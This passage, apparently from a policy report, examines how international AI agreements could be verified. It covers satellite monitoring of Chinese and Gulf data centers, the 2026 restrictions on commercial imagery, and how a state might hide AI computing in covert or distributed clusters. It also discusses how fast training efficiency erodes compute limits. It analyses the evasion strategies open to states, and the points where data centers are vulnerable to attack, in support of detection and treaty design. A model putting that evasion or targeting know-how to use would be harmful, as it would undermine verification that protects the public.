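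Counts of sites vary for similar reasons. Hanso reports 60 "intelligent computing centres" in 2023, while a Chinese government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. Many must be small, since the 184 centers with known capacity would average about 4,000 H100e each at 16-bit precision. A site of that size needs only several megawatts, far below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite analysis useful.

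### Computing rented abroad

A map of clusters inside China also leaves out the computing that Chinese companies use elsewhere. Strider and SCSP list two Chinese-owned AI data centers abroad, in Indonesia and the Philippines, and point to a Chinese policy that encourages more. Chinese companies can also rent chips from foreign owners. Overhead images don't show who is using those chips, and customs records show only that they arrived in the host country.

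In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026), the U.S. Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said that sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China need a license even when the chips go to another country, and that this requirement has been in force since 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

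That requirement applied to whoever acquired the chips, so it didn't cover companies that rented time on them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Satellites could help officials find a large new site in Malaysia, but officials need customer records or the data center operator's cooperation to identify its tenants and apply the rule.

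Chinese policy has also pushed computing abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, while the United States required Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 to use it only inside China. As a result, Nvidia had not shipped any H200s to China under its new licenses. As Chinese companies rent more computing abroad, the clusters in Inner Mongolia become a poorer indicator of what those companies can train.

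Ownership records don't always show who uses a data center's chips. Strider and SCSP linked at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers to the military, the defense industry or groups under American sanctions, but those organizations may only own a building or supply its equipment.

### The 2026 limits on satellite images

Analysts who study Chinese sites depend heavily on commercial satellite images, and in 2026 much of the supply of such images for another region was cut off. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A week later Planet Labs, a California company that photographs most of the world's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle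 East imagery amid Iran war* reported that the company at that stage called this its own decision.

On April 4 Planet went much further, telling customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, going back to March 9, because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. It would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, limited who could order new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating or that adversaries were targeting. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Vantor said the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's account that the government had asked all providers.

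The government did not need to use its legal powers. CJR explains that American satellite companies' licenses let the government order them to withhold images, a power called shutter control. Officials have never formally invoked it, and under a 2020 revision, any restriction should cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. A voluntary request has no such limits. It is also hard to refuse, because the US government is the companies' largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

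Researchers could still buy sharp images from Airbus, the European aerospace company, for a few hundred dollars each, and resellers offered pictures from European, South American and Asian satellites. Images from the European Sentinel satellites remained free. The Washington Post used images from Iranian state-affiliated media to count damage at American bases. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), the newspaper compared 109 of 128 such pictures with Sentinel-2 images. The comparison suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine, although Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to confirm small details.

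The European source then became less open too, when the European Union agreed on July 13 to an American request to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images by 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya English's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* explains that the delay covers part of the Sea of Oman. A 24-hour delay would make no practical difference to someone monitoring a construction project, but it showed that the supply of free images also depends on a political decision.

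Planet had begun to reopen its archive by then. In early July it restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, according to the Russian-language article *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026). In late November, Militarnyi described access to Planet's images of the region as only partly restored. The House Intelligence Committee had meanwhile asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. The plan could give officials more influence over what those companies sell.

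### What the limits mean for an agreement

The restrictions were about military targets, but they covered countries with large AI projects. Planet's restricted area included the Gulf states, and therefore Khazna's data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Anyone monitoring the site in the spring of 2026 would have needed another source for new images.

Data center construction is usually slow enough that analysts can wait two weeks for a picture. But Planet's images from March 9 onward were unavailable until about July 4, a gap of 117 days, which is almost as long as xAI reportedly took to build Colossus 1. Analysts could use the images later to reconstruct what had happened, but a government deciding whether a rival had broken an agreement might not be able to wait four months.

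An agreement that relied on images from American companies would also give Washington control over some of the evidence. China would have good reason to reject that, just as the United States would be wary of relying on Chinese companies. Both governments could use their own satellites, but commercial images would still help persuade allies and the public, because a government can publish them without revealing what its secret satellites can see. Commercial images would be more dependable if they came from companies in several countries, and if any treaty rule against blocking observation also covered informal requests to satellite companies.

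Competition makes a complete blackout unlikely. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling images of certain places, rivals, including Chinese providers, quickly offered them. If that is typical, a voluntary restriction limits journalists and researchers more than it limits foreign governments. It could still make public monitoring much worse, because few providers can match Planet's daily coverage.

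### Publishing exact locations

The same war strengthened the security case against publishing the locations of AI clusters. In early March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. An attacker with a public database could choose the largest sites and use close-up images to find their substations, cooling equipment and generators. Damage to a substation could stop a cluster without anyone entering the building.

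It is less clear that public images help a state carry out such attacks. The Space Review's article argues that Iran used commercial images, and probably Chinese and Russian ones, to target American facilities in the Gulf. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and noted that Iran had its own sources. On either account, a state that wants to attack a large data center has other ways to find it. An American site may also have a public address and appear in permit files and local planning agendas.

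Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and doubted that an indefinite delay was justified. A short delay works for troops and ships because they move, but a data center's coordinates remain useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands, so keeping them from attackers requires withholding them from the start.

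Secrecy would protect mainly against groups without satellites or trained analysts, such as saboteurs, who could otherwise find a ranked list of targets already published. It would also make it harder for residents to challenge polluting turbines and for researchers to check each other's estimates. Publishers could reduce the danger by giving the county and estimated capacity but omitting exact coordinates and labels on critical equipment. This would make little difference for the biggest American sites, because anyone who knows the county can find the building in an afternoon.

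## How well a state could hide AI computing

A covert cluster is one that a state has not declared and tries to keep others from finding. The Horinger campus doesn't fit that definition, because Huawei and local officials had talked openly about it before Epoch AI counted its fans. No large covert cluster is publicly known, so judgments about detection rest on physics, the history of secret nuclear sites and a good deal of guesswork. Analysts mostly agree that a state would struggle to hide a single cluster of the largest size. They are much less confident that it would struggle to hide the same chips spread over many small sites.

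### Power for half a million H100s

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China slow AI development together and monitor each other's chips. One branch of the scenario describes a covert project in enough detail to test. The project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million, but almost half of what Colossus 2 has today.

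The electricity this project would need depends on its chips. Except for the H100 row, the figures below come from dividing Epoch AI's estimate of each site's IT power by its estimate of the site's computing capacity, then multiplying by 500,000. None of the figures are the AI Futures Project's.

| Basis | IT power per H100e | IT power for 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 430 MW |
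| H100 chips, rough allowance | 1.2 kW | 600 MW |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab | 1.8 kW | 900 MW |
| Huawei campus, Horinger | 2.1 kW | 1,050 MW |

The allowance for H100s is a little low, because networking and other equipment would bring the total closer to 730 MW. The Horinger figure is probably high, because Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the racks there are empty. With full racks, it would be about 800 MW. Cooling and other overheads would add 20–40% to each of these numbers. A Chinese project using Chinese chips would therefore need roughly as much power as the city of San Diego, and one using the newest Nvidia chips would need about half as much.

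### What is hard to suppress

A one-gigawatt cluster has to get its electricity from a power plant on the site or through high-voltage lines and a large substation. A government can keep its grid records secret, but a foreign satellite can still photograph this equipment. National electricity statistics would not help an observer find the cluster. China, for example, uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 GW, so the cluster would add less than 0.1%.

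Nearly all of that electricity leaves the site as heat. A state hiding a cluster could change where the heat comes out, but not how much there is. This makes heat a more dependable sign than the shape of a building, although a thermal camera must be pointed at the right place and can't show what produced the heat.

Construction is also hard to hide from overhead imagery, because it usually takes more than a year. The harder task for observers is knowing where to look. Governments have sharper images and more analysts than any research group, but they keep secret how well they can search a country the size of China.

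Acquiring the chips would leave different evidence depending on who made them. If they came from Nvidia, the buyer would need most of the estimated 660,000 H100e that smugglers had moved to China through 2025, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a third of the country's computing power. If they came from Huawei, the project would take more than half of the company's expected output for 2026. Other Chinese companies would notice a shortage that large, but foreign analysts might not, because their estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by a factor of four.

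A project this size also needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, with strong precedents and uses for many kinds of violation. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An observer today might notice that a group of well-known AI researchers had stopped publishing and changed employers, though many researchers at private companies publish little anyway.

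### What is ambiguous

Heavy industry uses electricity on the same scale as a large AI training cluster. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW around the clock. An observer who measured only a site's power could not tell the smelter from a cluster. But a smelter also receives ore and ships metal, so watching the traffic in and out for long enough should distinguish the two.

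Military sites are harder to interpret because secrecy is normal there. Guards, backup power and closed roads aren't evidence of AI computing, and local people are used to not asking questions. Excavated rock and tunnel entrances are evidence of digging, but it could be for a mine, a bunker, a hydroelectric plant or a weapons store. An underground AI cluster would still need power and cooling connections to the surface.

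Syria's reactor at al-Kibar shows how long such uncertainty can last. American analysts had seen a large building there in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007, Israel shared photographs taken inside that showed it was a reactor, and bombed it that September. Without a human source, the analysts might never have determined the building's purpose from satellite images.

### How outsiders found secret nuclear sites

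The best-documented discoveries combined images with information from people, or depended on objects that look like nothing else.

In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. The group was right about the location but described the facility as a fuel production site. That December David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite images and concluded that the facility was probably a uranium enrichment plant. Construction had been under way for about two years.

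Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain on a military base near Qom. Western intelligence agencies secretly followed the work for years. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the plant on September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that others knew, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it four days later. Public analysts found the tunnel entrances in commercial images only after the announcement.

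China's missile silos are the best example of a successful search without a tip. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reported about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province, which Eveleth had found by looking through commercial satellite images of northwestern China. Work there had begun in early 2020. The next month Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, where construction had begun only about five months earlier. A third, in Inner Mongolia, followed in August. Analysts had learned from the first field what to look for, including the inflatable domes that covered the construction pits.

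A large AI cluster's power use would make it easier to find than Fordow, which was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges that use a tiny fraction of the power of 500,000 H100e. But the cluster would be harder to find than the silos, because hundreds of legal data centers look much like an illegal one. The silos had no civilian equivalent and stood in a regular grid across hundreds of square kilometers of desert.

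AI clusters are also harder to discover in time than nuclear plants. Outsiders exposed Natanz and Fordow before either was fully operating, partly because nuclear plants take many years to build and equip. A cluster can go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a training run may last only a few months after that. If discovery took as long as it did at Natanz, the state could have a trained model before outsiders found the cluster. The state could also move the chips, and finding the building might not lead a rival to the model.

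These histories are also a biased sample, because they include only sites that were found. A detection rate calculated from Natanz, Fordow and the silos would be 100%, whatever the true rate. Iraq shows that real programs can go undetected. Before the 1991 Gulf War, foreign intelligence agencies missed most of an Iraqi program to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method known for using a lot of electricity. Inspectors uncovered it in the summer of 1991 with help from a defector, and they had access only because Iraq had lost the war.

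### Adding up weak signs

Even if no single sign is reliable, several together could be. If each sign has its own chance of revealing a site, and the chances are independent, the state stays hidden only if every sign fails:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that power supply, heat, construction, chip purchases and staff each have a 30% chance of exposing a covert cluster:

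1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The result looks reassuring, but it depends on the five signs failing separately. In practice they are likely to fail together. A state that is good at secrecy will be careful about workers as well as chips, and an observer who never suspects a region will not order thermal images of it either. Suppose there is an even chance that the state is competent. Each sign then has a 5% chance of exposing a competent state and a 55% chance of exposing a careless one, so the average is still 30%:

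Competent: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Careless: 1 − 0.45⁵ ≈ 98%

Average: about 60%

If the signs always succeeded or failed together, all five would be no more useful than one, and the chance of detection would be 30%. So 83% is an upper limit if the signs tend to fail together. It is most misleading for a competent state, which is the most important kind to catch under an agreement.

The same problem affects detection over time. A 10% chance of discovery each year adds up to 65% over ten years if each year is independent of the others. A site that has gone unnoticed for three years is probably hard to detect, so its chance of discovery in the fourth year should be lower. New satellites, defectors or better software for searching images could raise it again.

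Observers also have to consider false alarms. Imagine a country with 10,000 large industrial and military sites, and suppose each of the five signs wrongly points to an innocent site 1% of the time. How many signs an observer demands before acting then makes a great difference, even if they are fully independent:

| Signs required | Chance of detecting the cluster | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
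| At least one | 83% | about 490 |
| At least two | 47% | about 10 |
| At least three | 16% | about 0.1 |

An intelligence agency can treat one sign as a reason to look more closely, and it can check 490 leads if it has a few years. A government that wanted to accuse a rival publicly would need more evidence, but it would miss most covert clusters if it required three of these signs. Closer examination makes the combination useful, because a satellite operator who points a better camera at a suspicious site is more likely to see the next sign. No public test has measured the real probabilities.

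### Many small sites

All of this applies to a single large cluster, which Scher and Thiergart expect a state breaking an agreement to avoid building. They write that without restrictions, large training runs will probably take place in a few large data centers, but under a ban a cheater could use distributed training, in which chips at several separate sites train one model. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, about as many as Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

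Satellite analysis is of little use for finding a site as small as 6 MW. Even if analysts recognized it as a data center, it would not stand out in China, where many of the listed AI centers are probably no larger. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, agrees that a state can't hide a frontier-scale data center, and finds that scattering the hardware makes physical detection much weaker but reduces efficiency.

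Spreading training across distant sites slows it down because chips ordinarily combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections.

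Newer methods make the sites communicate less. In DiLoCo, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for a fixed number of steps. It then sends only the difference between the old copy and its new one. The system averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back:

Change at one site = shared model − that site's model after its own steps

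New shared model = shared model − step size × average change

If the sites synchronize every 30 steps, they send a thirtieth as much data. But the copies of the model drift apart between synchronizations, so their average improves more slowly than a single model would.

### What distributed training has achieved

In *Covenant-72B*, the largest public test with open participation, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet connections. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The system accepted updates from at most 20 participants at a time, and from 16.9 on average. Participants synchronized every 30 steps and compressed each update more than 146-fold. They communicated for about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

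That percentage leaves out some of the loss, because chips can be busy while each operation teaches the model less than it would in a single cluster. Lidin and colleagues compared their model with similar ones trained in data centers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, against LLaMA-2's 84.3%. The team acknowledges that the comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models used different data and training methods. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is not evidence that the method can produce a leading model of 2026.

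Other projects tested different parts of the problem:

| Project | Model size | Participants or sites | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 at once | chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
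| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over the whole run | 63% of a centralized system's efficiency |

The company Pluralis Research went furthest in using weak, unreliable hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven stages so that no participant had to hold all of it. Most of the 330 contributors used consumer graphics chips, and over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster of H100s with the same total computing power. The model ended up only slightly worse than one Avraham and colleagues trained centrally for comparison. This test was better controlled than Covenant-72B's but used a much smaller model.

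Google's work is the most relevant to a state because it used real data centers. Google DeepMind (2026) trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which it describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports quality comparable to ordinary training across several model sizes. The team aimed to keep a run going when chips fail. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional run that could drop failed chips spent 40% of its time on useful work. Splitting the run into 16 independent groups raised that to 86%. Large companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve distributed training, whether or not anyone wants to evade an agreement.

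None of these runs used close to 100,000 chips. Covenant-72B used about 160 at a time and performed roughly 5 × 10²³ operations (by the usual approximation of six times parameters times tokens), about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ in a recent leading model. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computing of leading models. It also found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B fell below that trend, using only about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier.

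Epoch AI doubts that these volunteer projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade, but considers training at the largest scale over the internet technically feasible. A government could get chips more easily because it doesn't have to recruit volunteers, and it could connect its sites with its own cables. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. The volunteer projects are a poor guide to what a state could do, but they show that training across separate sites works over slow connections.

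Training becomes less efficient as it is split across more sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight reduced the effective training computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation gives a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. The same curve implies a loss of about 1.8-fold at 20 sites, so 100,000 chips spread across them would be worth about 56,000 in one place. A run of a few weeks would take nearly twice as long, which would not deter a determined state. Larger models may lose less, but problems not seen at small scale may also appear.

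Spreading the computing across many sites also gives observers more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, observers would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, that falls to 18%. Every site needs staff, chips and spare parts, and a single defector could know about several sites. But finding one 6 MW data center would prove little. The observer would still have to show that it held undeclared AI chips and that those chips were working with chips elsewhere, which no satellite image can do.

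### Plan A's estimates

The AI Futures Project assumes that China would divert chips for a year before an agreement began. If the United States carried out its side competently, the group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of cheating. That is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e out of a world total of 200 million. The group's median was at one point about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later. The scenario's project of 500,000 H100e is therefore toward the low end of the group's range.

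In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of AI computing. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text but writes about it independently. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare. Both figures are far above the 46% of world capacity that Epoch AI has located from outside, mostly because Plan A's governments would have customer records from Nvidia and TSMC and would let each other's inspectors in. The 98.5% estimate depends on that cooperation.

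The group thinks a covert project would fall behind because about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research in the open. The declared projects would then have about 200 times as much computing for research as a covert project with 500,000 H100e. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Most of its chips would wear out or become obsolete in that time, so it would keep needing replacements, and each delivery could reveal the project.

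The AI Futures Project also considers it very likely that someone would eventually detect a project of 500,000 H100e, though it is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. In the scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of reliable lie detectors and new ways to verify what chips are doing. Those tools don't yet exist in the necessary form, so the governments' confidence in the scenario is weak evidence of what a government could detect in the next few years.

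Past smuggling is a reason to suspect that the range is too low. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3% of the world total, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The comparison is inexact because smugglers had more than three years, export controls were weaker than the chip registry in Plan A, and many buyers were ordinary companies that did not need to hide their data centers from their own government. But the smuggling happened while the US government was trying to stop it, and most known cases became public long after the chips had left.

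The United States could also cheat. It has most of the world's AI computing, so diverting 1% of its chips would yield several times as many as diverting 1% of China's. China would have to rely on leaks, permits and the press to detect this. These are much better sources of information in the United States, but a classified program could avoid some of them. When the scenario was published, one critic argued that either government could probably build a covert project with more chips and knowledge than any outsider has.

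### The objection from better algorithms

Several critics accept the AI Futures Project's chip estimate but dispute what those chips could do. One commenter on the project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant clusters would delay the danger without removing it. Another reader doubted this, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. The AI Futures Project has a concern similar to the first commenter's, and its plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. It reasons that new algorithms can leak to a covert project while chips can't, so it prefers to let declared computing grow.

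Another critic compared the chips with the human brain. By one common estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 can perform at least as many, so 1.5 million of them could in principle run a million or more human-level minds. This is a reason not to assume that 0.75% of the world's computing is harmless. It is weaker evidence of what a covert project could achieve soon, because estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude and nobody has a program that uses chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons.

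A covert project might also become visible when the state tried to benefit from it. One participant in the debate pointed out that an AI used to build robots, drones or chip factories would need a large industrial expansion, which rivals would notice and could attack. That argument is weaker for uses that need no factories, such as cyberattacks.

Alexander concedes that once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of equipment a university owns, two governments that distrust each other can no longer make such a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The size of cluster a state could hide matters only relative to the size it would need, and the size needed falls every year.

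## What a cluster's size says about the AI it produces

A rival who counts a cluster's cooling fans in satellite images learns something useful only if larger clusters tend to produce more capable AI. In general they do, because developers need compute to train models and to test better ways of training them. But the compute needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, and much of the largest developers' compute goes to serving users or running experiments.

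### Why developers keep buying chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI so far to growth in compute, and developers' spending suggests they agree. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but a large share goes to research.

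Research needs compute because someone has to test each new idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

Speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this model, doubling compute with the same labor makes progress about 37% faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). The exponents are assumptions, but the model affects how to read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute at the same time. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

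In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 improvements in training methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took substantial compute to develop, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett still doubts that limits on compute alone would slow such innovation much.

If size were a good guide to capability, the developers with the most compute should also have the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

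| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A company's compute only roughly matches the capability of its AI. Meta's lab had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described Meta the following May as spending heavily to catch up. Single sites are a worse guide than company totals. SpaceXAI comes last in the table, but it owns Colossus 2, which now has the most computing capacity of any site on Epoch AI's list.

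### Kaplan's figures

The best recent evidence against relying on size comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of its models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. According to the Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that in a single run. Kaplan and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish say outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's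 models.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which the word "most" in the disclosure allows. The same user had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s to train, and cut the guess to 25,000 after the disclosure.

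A run of 10²⁶ operations doesn't need a very large site. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations:

10²⁶ / (6.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 16,000 H100s

16,000 × 1.45 kW ≈ 23 MW of IT power

That is below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite analysis useful. Colossus 2 could perform about 70 times as many operations in the same 90 days.

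Owning 16,000 H100s would not be enough to reproduce one of these models. Anthropic also used compute for experiments, generating training data, and runs that failed or taught it something, and it keeps its methods secret. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Kaplan's data also show that a model's capability can change substantially after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of test results. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that different stages of training turn compute into capability at different rates, so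 the total number of operations leaves out important information.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to help define which models they cover, and since June Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, suitable for deciding which models deserve a closer look but not what to do about them.

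### How fast training becomes more efficient

Kaplan's statement gives a direction but no rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated one from public test results. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores:

Expected score = S(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This lets the researchers compare an old model with a new one even if nobody gave them the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

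Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for the same capability:

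exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on only a few models. The estimate is fivefold from the first Llama generation alone, fourfold from the second and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was ninefold. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from another model's output, because the compute used in their final training run understates the total that went into them.

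By these numbers, compute matters more than Kaplan's wording suggests. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 with compute held fixed. Larger training runs would account for most of the rest, or a little under half of the gain.

The balance may have shifted since that study. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is hard to explain by size alone. If each doubling of compute lowers loss by a fixed amount, training compute would have had to double seven times as often. The largest sites have grown about 3.3-fold a year, and doubling seven times as often would mean growing more than 4,000-fold a year. But benchmark scores have not improved correspondingly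 faster, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, and researchers don't agree on why.

### How a fixed size limit ages

Suppose two governments agreed today that no site could exceed the 1.11 million H100e of Colossus 2. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a site one thirty-sixth as large could do the same training two years later. The table also shows what would happen at half and double that rate, with power calculated from Colossus 2's present chips:

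| Efficiency gain per year | Size needed after one year (H100e) | Size needed after two years (H100e) | IT power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 370,000 | 123,000 | 105 MW |
| 6-fold | 185,000 | 31,000 | 26 MW |
| 12-fold | 93,000 | 7,700 | 7 MW |

Training that now takes Colossus 2 would still need a site that satellites can measure fairly well at half the rate, but at double the rate it would fit in a data center about the size that Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to use. The size needed would fall tenfold in about 25 months at the slow rate, 15 at the central one and 11 at the fast one. Newer chips would also reduce the power needed. If they keep improving as they have at the largest sites, the 26 MW in the middle row would be about 13 MW, so a limit set in megawatts would become outdated sooner than one set in H100e.

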